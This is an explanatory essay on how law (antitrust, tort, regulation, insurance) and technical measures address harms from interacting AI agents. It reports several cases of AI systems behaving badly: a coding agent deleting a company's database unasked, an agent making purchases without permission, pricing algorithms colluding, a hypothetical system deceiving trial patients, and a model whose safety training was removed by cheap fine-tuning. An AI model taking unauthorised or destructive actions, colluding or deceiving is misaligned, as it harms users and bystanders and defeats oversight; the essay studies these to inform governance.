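# Which multi-party AI harms the law can address, and which need technical measures

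## Harms with many parties, and the means of preventing them

People and firms increasingly hand tasks to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. When agents with different owners meet in a market, on a road or on a computer network, they can together cause losses that no owner intended, often to people who chose none of the agents. Antitrust law, tort liability, regulation and policing all exist to stop one person's conduct from harming another, but they developed around human decision-makers. Lawyers and AI researchers disagree about how much of this harm these institutions can still prevent, and how much must be prevented by changing the software.

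In 2011, two simple pricing formulas drove the price of a book on Amazon to $23,698,655.93. Michael Eisen describes the case in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which is kept in the AI Incident Database. A postdoctoral researcher in his biology laboratory went to Amazon for another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic, and two sellers had new copies. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the seller profnath set its price at 99.83% of its rival's, while the rival, bordeebook, charged 127% of profnath's. Either rule is harmless if the other price stays fixed. Together, they multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.27, or about 1.268, in every round, so the price grows without limit. Starting from $100, it would take about 52 rounds to reach $23,698,655.93, the price on 18 April, when profnath noticed.

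*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes the episode as amusing and harmless, which is fair for a book about flies. If the sellers had been pricing a scarce medicine, a buyer would have suffered a real loss, and neither seller's formula alone would have caused it.

Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in a decision an externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders a consumable. The order changes a rival supplier's revenue and, if the consumable matters for safety, the risk to workers, though neither the supplier nor the workers had a say in authorising the agent. Not every externality is a wrong, since competition depends on suppliers being allowed to take sales from worse ones. Here, a multi-party harm means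 one that arises from the actions or interaction of AI systems belonging to several people or firms, or that falls on anyone outside the deployment.

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. HotNews.ro's *Confesiunea unui agent AI*, a Romanian report drawing on The Guardian, relays the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane, that the agent had a routine task and nobody had asked for a deletion. This was a failure of single-system alignment, which means getting one AI system to do what its own user or owner wants. It also caused multi-party harm, because customers who had chosen neither PocketOS nor its agent arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had lost access to their bookings. But an agent that did what PocketOS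 wanted would have prevented that harm too, whereas on Amazon each program was already doing what its owner had set it to do.

### Counting the people and the systems

Andrew Critch and David Krueger provided terms for these differences in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on preventing human extinction from AI. They treat the use of AI as delegation and label each case by the number of people and then the number of AI systems. In single/single delegation, one person delegates a task to one system. An institution organised well enough to act as one person also counts as single, so PocketOS and its coding agent are a single/single case. A company that runs a fleet of its own agents is a single/multi case. Several owners who share control of one system are a multi/single case. Many owners with many systems are a multi/multi case, and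 the two booksellers are about the smallest possible example.

Critch and Krueger expect that once someone has a powerful AI system that works, the number of stakeholders and the number of such systems will both grow. They call this the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders will want a share in controlling the system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators also have reason to sell copies, and other research groups have reason to build their own.

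Scale adds another difficulty, which Critch quantified in a 2020 overview of AI research areas. If an operation will happen a million times and must never cause a given disaster, being even 55% sure of avoiding that disaster requires being about 99.99994% sure of each operation on average, because 0.9999994 to the power of one million is roughly 0.55. A developer that tests one agent for one customer could miss a failure rate far above the 0.00006% this allows. Critch concluded that progress on single/single alignment is inadequate for existential safety, though the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has publicly disagreed with him on this point.

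Who can fix a problem also depends on how many parties are involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, sorts deployments by the rules that the agents' owners share. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can change any of them. Where several organisations deploy agents on a common platform under agreed rules, none of them can change every agent, and their incentives can conflict. On the open internet, no central authority governs the whole system. Across these three settings, a firm has fewer and fewer of the controls it would need, so it can run its own agents with great care and still have no way to stop a failure that starts between its agents and someone else's.

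### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide multi-agent failures by asking whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate, and how far the agents' objectives overlap.

Miscoordination arises when agents share an objective but choose incompatible actions. One demonstration used two GPT-3.5 models, one fine-tuned on the American practice of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without this training. The models are old and the training made a clash almost certain, so the result is little evidence of how often this would happen on real roads. But it does show that two systems can block an emergency vehicle even when each follows a good rule.

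Conflict covers cases in which the agents' goals differ but are not completely opposed. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome in such a setting that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one party could have done better without another doing worse. War and overfishing both fit this definition. In GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues, language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. When one agent began to take too much, others often responded by taking more. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but greater skill does not remove the incentive to overuse a shared resource.

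Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason to oppose, usually secret and at their expense. In the report's market example, German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their strategies to collude. Antitrust law has difficulty with such cases because margins alone cannot establish whether anyone made an agreement.

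These labels describe the relation between agents, and real cases do not always sit neatly under one of them. Hammond and colleagues mention the fly book in a footnote on collusion, yet neither seller stood to gain from a price nobody would pay, so by their own definitions it looks more like conflict. The distinction earns its keep in thinking about remedies. Owners whose agents miscoordinate lose by it and want a cure, and Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to shrink as AI systems become more capable. They warn that conflict and collusion may grow worse with capability, because there the agents' objectives are themselves at odds with the outcome people want. They also list seven risk factors that can feed any of the three failures:

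- information asymmetries,
- network effects,
- selection pressures,
- destabilising dynamics,
- problems of commitment and trust,
- emergent agency (goals or capabilities that appear only in the group),
- weaknesses in multi-agent security.

### What the law forbids, and who can act on it

Details differ between countries; the examples here are mostly American.

**Antitrust.** Antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Plain agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide markets are illegal per se, which means no justification is accepted, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC, the Department of Justice and state attorneys general can all bring cases, but the FTC says most suits come from businesses and individuals seeking damages. Courts can award victims triple damages, order the conduct to stop, fine a corporation $100 million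 or more and send individuals to prison for up to ten years.

**Tort liability.** Tort law makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause, most often by failing to take reasonable care when they had a duty to. Product liability extends this to makers of defective goods. The injured person brings the case, and the court can order compensation and sometimes an injunction. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points to a related doctrine, unjust enrichment, under which courts could take away profits that an AI developer made unjustly at other people's expense.

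**Regulation.** Regulators enforce duties that apply before anyone is harmed. Depending on its powers, an agency can inspect, fine, withdraw a licence or order a product off the market. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, describes one current proposal, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would require consumer-facing agents to act under documented, limited and revocable authorisation from the user and to keep records of what they did.

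**Policing.** Criminal law forbids acts such as fraud, theft and breaking into computers. Most crimes require criminal intent, which can be purpose, knowledge or recklessness. Police investigate, public prosecutors bring the case, and courts can imprison or fine offenders and confiscate assets. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a user whose agent enlists other agents, which may create agents of their own. Each additional agent puts the user's instructions further from the final act and makes the user's intent harder to prove.

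Many of these legal mechanisms apply after a harm and deter the next one by making the expected penalty larger than the expected gain. Regulation can apply earlier. A legislature can also tax the activity, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for this where AI firms keep the gains and leave others with the burdens, for example when data centres strain a region's supply of clean and affordable water.

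### What technical measures add

A technical measure is a change to an AI system or the infrastructure it runs on that prevents a harm or makes it traceable. People who call for technical measures may mean different things.

A technical measure is often how a firm complies with the law. To meet its duty under Warner's bill, a developer would need software that keeps the agent within the user's authorisation and lets the user withdraw that authorisation. Engineering can also make a legal duty possible. Critch argues that lawmakers seldom impose demands that look technically out of reach, so large companies can dismiss a demand as unfulfillable when the method for meeting it is ten years of research away. It is harder for them to do so once a method has been published.

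Other measures supply the evidence that enforcement needs. In the ordering example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a bad order has at least five joint causes: the vendor's web page, the retrieval step that let the page in, the model that followed it, the authority that allowed the agent to buy, and the review cycle that let the order repeat. Without a record linking decisions to actions, a court cannot apportion the loss. *Operational Agency* (2026) raises a worse case. An agent may pick up a harmful strategy from thousands of others on a platform built for agents to interact, such as Moltbook, which had some 1.5 million agents in February 2026. The agent's conduct may then not trace back to any one person's choices.

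Current tools for reading such records are weak. *AUDITA* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the best judge-style methods, which assess a failed task from its log, identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time. *AUDITA* proposes a rival method, so its criticism of the others should be read with some caution. But it also objects that they all assume the log is genuine, which somebody will contest once money is at stake, and that objection is hard to dismiss. Its own method re-runs events with a suspected cause removed to see whether the harm still occurs.

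Other measures can substitute for law when it cannot act in time. No court could have intervened in the nine seconds that PocketOS had. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that the ability to undo an agent's actions could similarly prevent miscoordination or escalation. A regulator may well require the circuit breaker, so the same device can both help the exchange comply with the law and substitute for a court ruling that would come months too late.

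Companies have much stronger incentives to build some of these measures than others. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival AI companies are working together on shared protocols for communication between agents. Hammond and colleagues had predicted this, since such protocols make agents more useful and bring in revenue. But they expected firms to build too few tools for monitoring and incident reporting. Firms have reason to hold back on these tools, because a good log may be the evidence that loses them a lawsuit.

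### The dispute

One camp thinks existing law is largely sufficient. Maarten Herbosch, whose article The Regulatory Review summarises, argues that tort law needs only targeted refinements, that courts could treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, and that the problems of causation resemble ones that medical malpractice law already handles. Others think law will be enough if legislatures and courts reform it. Christina Lee wants agency law, the law of people who act for others, to cover developers who continue to shape an agent's behaviour after a user has taken it on. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) calls for certification before agents make market decisions, because they can keep prices up together and leave no usable evidence. It also doubts that technical safeguards can be the main defence. A third group says that some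 harms require changes to the systems themselves. Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors want law-following AI, agents that refuse illegal actions even when their principals would gain from them, while *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) warns that systems can produce harmful markets even when they faithfully carry out instructions. In an earlier version of this debate, Critch and Krueger cited the Montreal Protocol, which banned ozone-destroying chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, as a reason to hope that institutions will cope. As a reason for doubt, they cited the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which grew out of competing firms' trading algorithms. They declined to predict which would prove the better guide and recommended preparing technical solutions anyway. Part of the disagreement comes from the harms each side has in mind. Lawsuits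 can follow the injuries Herbosch discusses, but not the human extinction that concerns Critch and Krueger.

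## When the threat of damages or fines prevents harm

A firm that harms strangers has little financial reason to stop unless someone pays it to stop or makes it pay for the harm. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the people involved could settle this by bargaining. If a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops, one of them can pay the other to change something, and if bargaining costs nothing they will agree on the cheapest solution, whoever has the legal right. Coase recognised that bargaining does cost something, and the cost rises quickly with the number of people affected. The car-rental customers who lost out when PocketOS's coding agent deleted its database had probably never heard of the agent, so they could hardly have paid for better safeguards beforehand. Even if they had known about it, each would have preferred to let the others pay. Damages and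 fines can substitute for bargaining by making the firm pay for some of the harm it could have prevented.

### How large the penalty must be

The law does not require precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. Judge Learned Hand gave the standard test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. Omitting a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident, and L is the loss the accident would cause.

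A firm that cares only about money takes a precaution when it costs less than the expected penalty for omitting it. The expected penalty is the chance that the firm will be held liable, multiplied by the amount it would then pay.

Suppose a firm saves $10 million by deploying an agent without a precaution, and the omission causes outsiders $30 million of harm on average. The firm is negligent under Hand's test. But the victims have trouble finding out whose agent hurt them, so the chance of liability is only 0.2. If the court awards damages of $30 million, the firm expects to pay $6 million and still gains $4 million by omitting the precaution. To deter the omission, the penalty must exceed $50 million (10 ÷ 0.2 = 50).

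Suppose the firm has only $20 million in assets. No award can take more than that, so the expected penalty is at most 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million. If better records of what agents did raise the chance of liability above 0.5, the expected penalty rises above $10 million. That is enough to deter the firm, and the court does not need to award more than ordinary compensation. If the firm had less than $10 million in assets, even certain liability would not deter it.

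In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, who developed much of this theory, gives a general correction for a low chance of liability. The court divides the harm by the chance that the injurer has to pay. In the example, that gives $150 million, three times the sum needed to deter this particular firm. The larger figure is useful when the court does not know what the precaution costs, because it makes the expected penalty equal to the $30 million harm. Any firm able to pay would then take every precaution that costs less than $30 million and skip those that cost more. Shavell would reserve such awards for injurers who are likely to escape liability, such as a firm that dumps toxic waste at night. For harm that everyone can see, he thinks extra damages generally make firms too cautious.

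Legal scholars long treated injurers who escape suit and injurers who cannot pay as the same problem. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating them. The distinction matters because a bigger award makes up for a low chance of liability only if the firm has the money to pay it.

Customers can also give firms a reason to be careful, even without liability. Shavell shows that when customers can see how risky each firm's product is, they pay less for the riskier ones. People outside the deployment buy nothing from the firm, so they cannot put this pressure on it.

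### Choosing between liability and regulation

A legislature can also require the precaution directly. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

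Liability lets the firm choose its own precautions, which makes sense when the firm knows more than the regulator. An AI developer has seen its own test results, and a company deploying an agent knows which accounts and databases the agent can reach. This advantage shrinks when the danger comes from how different parties' systems interact. The two Amazon booksellers each knew their own pricing formula, but Amazon was better placed to see both prices climbing. A regulator with access to a platform's records may likewise know more about a group of agents than any of their owners does.

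The largest AI developers could compensate the victims of most ordinary accidents, but a start-up with little money can rent the same models and give them the same access to customers' systems. The case for regulation is stronger when the possible harm exceeds a firm's assets.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a case where liability worked. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. He sued, and in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. Moffatt knew who had misled him and how much money he had lost. By contrast, when OpenAI's agent Operator bought a reporter $31.43 worth of eggs without permission, the loss was too small to justify a lawsuit. A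 million such purchases would cost people about $31 million, but unless the victims could combine their claims, the expected penalty would be close to zero.

Haykel reports that American courts typically treat standalone software as a service, which keeps it outside product liability. Makers of self-driving and driver-assistance systems escaped liability in most cases, until a jury in August 2025 found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot. Some harms are unlikely to reach a court. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere with elections. It also describes a developer that publishes details of its training process, which helps its rivals catch up and may push the leading firms to hurry. Even if someone is eventually hurt, the chain of causes is too long for a claim against that developer.

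Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because a regulator has to check firms that will never hurt anyone, whereas a court looks at a firm's conduct only after an accident. Shavell (2012) adds that courts can therefore examine behaviour in more detail. The saving matters if millions of small businesses use agents and few of them cause serious harm. But some duties are cheap to check in advance. A platform can test automatically whether an agent identifies its owner, for much less than it costs to litigate one disputed transaction.

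These considerations rarely all favor the same approach. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. An earlier version of his article on the four factors (1983) concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to face direct constraints. On that reasoning, liability can handle most chatbot errors like Air Canada's, while harms that are spread thinly over many people, hard to trace or potentially enormous also need regulation.

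### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observes that someone with $30,000 has no more to fear from a judgment of $100,000 than from one of $30,000. An electric utility worth $100 million may therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and then spend too little on running it safely.

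How badly this weakens deterrence depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Suppose an accident would cost outsiders $100 million, and the firm that might cause it has $50 million. If the court requires $3 million of care, the sums, in millions of dollars, are:

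| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Care plus expected harm | Firm's expected cost, strict liability | Firm's expected cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 6% | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3% | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |

Spending $3 million on care is best for everyone taken together. Under strict liability the firm spends only $1 million, because it ignores the half of the harm it could not pay for. Under negligence it spends $3 million, because meeting the standard frees it from liability. If the firm had only $20 million, spending nothing would have an expected cost of $2 million under either rule. That is less than its total expected cost with any amount of care, so neither rule would lead it to take care.

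A negligence rule has two weaknesses when applied to AI. Courts have to decide how much care is enough, and there is little settled practice to guide them for agents that act on their own. A firm that takes enough care also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may deploy more agents than it would if it paid for all the harm. Strict liability avoids both problems, but only for firms that can afford to pay the damages.

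One of the remedies Shavell considers is to make a second party liable if it has money and some control over the injurer, as when a large contractor is liable for harm caused by a small subcontractor. A developer could similarly be liable for harm caused by the small companies that deploy its model, though courts would have to divide the damages between firms. Another remedy is for the state to require a minimum level of assets, but this excludes some firms that ought to operate. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of losses but, because accidents are unlikely, has expected losses of only about $100,000. An owner who could easily cover the expected losses may not have $2 million in the bank. An asset requirement for AI would burden start-ups most and could leave the market to the biggest developers.

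Another option is to tax the risk itself. If a release of pollution has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, a firm with $100,000 could not pay for the accident, but it could pay a $10,000 tax. But to set the tax, the state must know the expected harm in advance. It may have decades of data on pollution, but it has none on AI catastrophes, and experts disagree widely about the odds.

### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that has not happened

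Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to make developers pay for catastrophic risks through ordinary lawsuits. He argues in the magazine Noema that an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the developer has no financial reason to prevent further harm. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil says that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such cases. He would therefore make developers pay for this risk earlier, by adding punitive damages when a system causes a smaller, related harm.

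Weil gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces some patients, who fall ill and sue. The developer learns that the system is misaligned, and is lucky to learn this from a harm that a court can compensate. If training and deploying the system had carried a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction, Weil would have the developer pay a millionth of the estimated monetary cost of extinction, shared among the injured patients.

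Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from outcomes too costly for anyone to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the larger risk. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the larger risk, EP is 1, and if they reduce the larger risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all compensable injuries. If N is $500 million, CT is $50 million and CP is $5 million, a plaintiff with an average EP would receive $50 million in punitive damages. A plaintiff with half the average EP would receive $25 million.

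Juries already estimate compensation, but N is much harder to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test for specific routes to catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate whether the system could take it and, if so, how likely it would be to do so. The total would be a lower bound, because the evaluators will not think of every route. The evaluators would also have to ignore the harm to the patients, since the developer did not know about it when it deployed the system.

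Small differences in these estimates would greatly change the damages. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use to assess safety rules, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean damages of $80 billion. A jury that preferred an expert who put the risk ten times lower would award $8 billion. For a one-in-a-thousand risk, damages would be $80 trillion, which no developer could pay, and the judgment-proof problem would return. So punitive damages alone can work only for quite small risks of extinction. According to a Harvard College (2026) notice for one of his talks, Weil's framework also includes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

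Firms might also learn to avoid lawsuits without reducing the danger. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate warning shots, the smaller accidents that reveal a larger risk, but do little to prevent the catastrophe itself. He replies that this is why his formula gives so much weight to how closely each injury is tied to the catastrophe. Under the formula, a developer that cuts compensable harm but leaves N unchanged also still owes the same total in punitive damages, spread over fewer injuries. But a developer that eliminates compensable harm completely owes nothing, and this could happen with a system that behaves well until it causes a disaster. Weil concedes that his approach fails for risks that give no warning.

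The proposal would need changes in American law because, according to Weil's summary of the same post, victims must prove negligence and punitive damages are tightly limited. He would apply strict liability, which courts already use for blasting with explosives. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies that liability should be central because it directly addresses the main problem, that developers and their customers take most of the benefits while outsiders bear most of the risk. He accepts that it has little effect on government agencies, which often have legal immunity, or on foreign developers with no assets in the victims' country.

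### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Insurance can cover a judgment larger than a firm's assets. But firms that could not pay such a judgment have little reason to buy it. Shavell's 1986 paper points out that someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 judgment spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. The state can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers.

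Compulsory liability insurance works well if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. It then charges careless firms more, which gives them a reason to improve. If the insurer cannot see this, compulsory cover can make firms less careful. Shavell imagines a utility with $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. Without the policy, it could lose everything it owns, so it might pay for extra inspections and staff training. With the policy, it may skip them if doing so would not affect the premium or a later claim. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) reaches the same conclusion for insurance requirements in general.

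Nuclear insurance has worked better in practice than this example suggests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that American utilities largely refused to build commercial reactors without affordable insurance, which was one reason Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act required operators to carry insurance, channelled liability so that victims knew whom to pursue, and provided government money for losses beyond the insurance. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, spreads losses over many companies and many years of premiums. The study finds that the pool works hard to price the risk at each reactor site and has made a profit.

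The same study acknowledges that limits on the policies protect the insurers from catastrophic losses, so their success applies only to the part of the risk they bear. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which recommends nuclear power as a model for AI, notes that the Price-Anderson Act also caps the industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it. Shavell's theory predicts too little care when the law caps damages below the harm. Nuclear regulators can make up for some of that shortfall in care with licensing and inspections, and a copy of the Act for AI would need something similar.

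Critics also object to the nuclear comparison itself, on the grounds that nuclear weapons are centrally controlled and physically constrained, while AI is not. *Catastrophic Liability* replies that its model is civilian power generation. That is only partly convincing, because a reactor also stands in one place and has one operator, whereas a harmful chain of transactions may involve agents from a dozen firms. The paper also concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear than those of nuclear accidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what would count as an "AI incident" under a policy. It is harder to tell whether a group of trading agents has had an accident than whether a reactor has leaked radiation.

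Insurers in 2026 treat AI risk unevenly. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes affirmative coverage, where a policy expressly covers an AI risk, from silent exposures, where an ordinary policy neither mentions nor excludes the risk, and from exclusions. These differences affect deterrence. When coverage is silent, the premium may not depend on how the firm runs its agents, which is the situation Shavell warned about. When the risk is excluded, the victim can recover only from what the firm owns. Only affirmative coverage gives the insurer a clear reason to ask about safeguards before setting a price. The paper cites research by Talesh showing that cyber insurers already act as unofficial regulators by turning disputed risks into conditions for coverage.

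To do this for AI, insurers must estimate how likely a loss is and how large it could get. They have few past incidents to learn from, and a flaw in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that earlier proposals for insuring agents mostly take the estimate of losses as given. It tries to derive the estimate from an agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in and what its customers stand to lose. Records of these could let an insurer reward careful firms, and could help the victim of an accident sue a firm that was careless.

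### When no one knows how to prevent the harm

The threat of damages can make a firm take a precaution only if one exists, and with AI it may not. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin describe a 2023 experiment on a language model that Meta had trained at an estimated cost of $5 million. The model refused to help someone obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. After researchers removed its safeguards with about $200 of further training, it gave step-by-step advice. If Meta did not know how to build safeguards that survive such retraining, the threat of damages could only persuade it not to release the model in a form that others can retrain. Haykel similarly concludes that a developer can cause harm without being grossly negligent, citing Operator, which bought the eggs despite safeguards that OpenAI had built to prevent purchases without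 permission.

If no reasonable precaution exists, a firm is not negligent for failing to take one, so under a negligence rule it can deploy the system and leave the losses with the victims. A court could decide that deploying the system was itself negligent, but Shavell observes that negligence standards rarely govern how much of an activity a firm engages in. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm even if it was not negligent, so it deploys only if it expects to gain more than it will pay in damages. Keeping the system off the market may well be the right outcome, but people then lose any benefits it would have brought.

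Strict liability also gives firms a reason to look for better precautions, since finding them would reduce the damages they pay. But Weil's *The limits of liability* explains that safety research is a public good. Rivals can use a firm's discoveries, so the firm that paid for the research gets only part of the benefit and will do less of it than society needs. Weil suggests supporting this research with prizes, other public subsidies and private philanthropy. Arbel and his co-authors, who think existing legal doctrine is poorly equipped for highly capable AI, want regulators to oversee the technology itself while governments and companies invest in making it safer.

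## Price agreements made through software

Every firm knows how to avoid fixing prices by setting its prices independently, whereas a developer may not know how to make its model safe. The penalties for price fixing are also heavy. But courts find it difficult to recognise an agreement between competitors who bought the same software and may never have spoken to each other.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

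Antitrust law does not forbid high prices. Prices may rise because costs have risen or because customers like a product more, and a court has no reliable way to work out what the price should have been. Even when sellers keep prices high by watching one another, it is hard to say what they should do instead. For example, if two petrol stations face each other and each owner knows the other would match a price cut within the hour, neither cuts. The owners could easily obey an order not to discuss prices with each other. But Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued in 1962 that a court could not sensibly forbid them from keeping prices high in this way, because it would have to order each owner to ignore the other.

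Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts read all three words as requiring some form of agreement. The usual tests, collected in the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), include a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". The agreement doesn't have to be signed, and competitors who agree on a price have broken the law even if they sometimes charge a different one.

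Plaintiffs rarely have direct proof of an agreement, so courts let them rely on circumstantial evidence. Similar prices are not enough, because the two petrol stations would have those without an agreement. Plaintiffs must also show what lawyers call plus factors, mainly a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of an ordinary conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. The first two count for less where there are only a few sellers, because sellers like the petrol stations already have a motive to keep prices high and a good reason not to cut them.

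Once plaintiffs have shown an agreement, the court asks whether it is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, which covers price-fixing between competitors, the court treats the agreement as unreasonable without examining its effects, because such agreements almost always reduce competition. Under the rule of reason, the court studies the market and weighs the harm to competition against any benefits. That can take years and extensive expert evidence, so plaintiffs much prefer the per se rule. The Justice Department reserves criminal charges for conduct that the per se rule covers.

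A shared software supplier complicates this because each competitor has a contract with the supplier and perhaps none with the others. Lawyers compare the arrangement to a wheel in which the supplier is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement between the competitors is the rim. Without a rim, there is no price-fixing conspiracy between competitors, so the per se rule does not apply.

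European Union law covers more than United States law because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In the Dyestuffs case of 1972, the EU Court of Justice defined these practices as coordination in which firms have not reached an actual agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. As in the United States, a firm may still react to what it sees its rivals do. But when competitors exchange their pricing plans and carry on trading, the Court presumes that they used what they learned, and a single meeting can be enough. United States courts would usually treat the same exchange as evidence of an agreement or weigh it under the rule of reason.

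### Agreements that people wrote into software

The easiest case involved two British companies, Trod and GB Eye, which sold posters and frames on Amazon's UK site. The Competition and Markets Authority found in 2016 that they had agreed not to undercut each other, and that from 2011 to 2015 they carried this out largely with automatic repricing software. They didn't need secret data because Amazon displays every seller's price. Each company's own program set its prices using rules that staff had chosen to fit the agreement. Messages between the companies proved the agreement. GB Eye avoided a fine by reporting the cartel, while Trod paid £163,371. In the United States, David Topkins pleaded guilty in 2015 to a similar scheme for posters on Amazon and agreed to pay a $20,000 criminal fine.

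Like the poster sellers, the two Amazon booksellers whose formulas drove a book about flies to $23 million used software that reacted to a rival's public price. An outsider who saw only the prices could not have told which pair had an agreement. Investigators could identify the agreement in the poster case because the people involved had written to each other.

In *Eturas*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in 2016, about 30 competing Lithuanian travel agencies used an online booking system run by Eturas. In 2009 the system's administrator sent them a message through it announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the software to apply the cap. Agencies could still offer bigger discounts, but had to take extra technical steps to do so. They had not written to each other or shared confidential prices, and were linked only by the message and the software that enforced the cap.

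The Court held that a national court could not assume that an agency had read the message merely because Eturas sent it. But if an agency knew what was in the message, the court could presume that it had joined a concerted practice. The agency could rebut this by objecting openly, by reporting the cap to the authorities, or with other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving discounts above the cap.

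American courts can reach a similar result, though the plaintiff has to persuade them to infer an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator sent film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and demanded minimum ticket prices. The distributors complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each distributor took part knowing that the plan needed the others.

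### RealPage and confidential rents

RealPage is the largest American supplier of commercial software for setting apartment rents. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's programs recommended rents using confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the government alleged that RealPage had designed the software to push rents up. For example, the programs would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' rents, but they could go above the corresponding ceiling.

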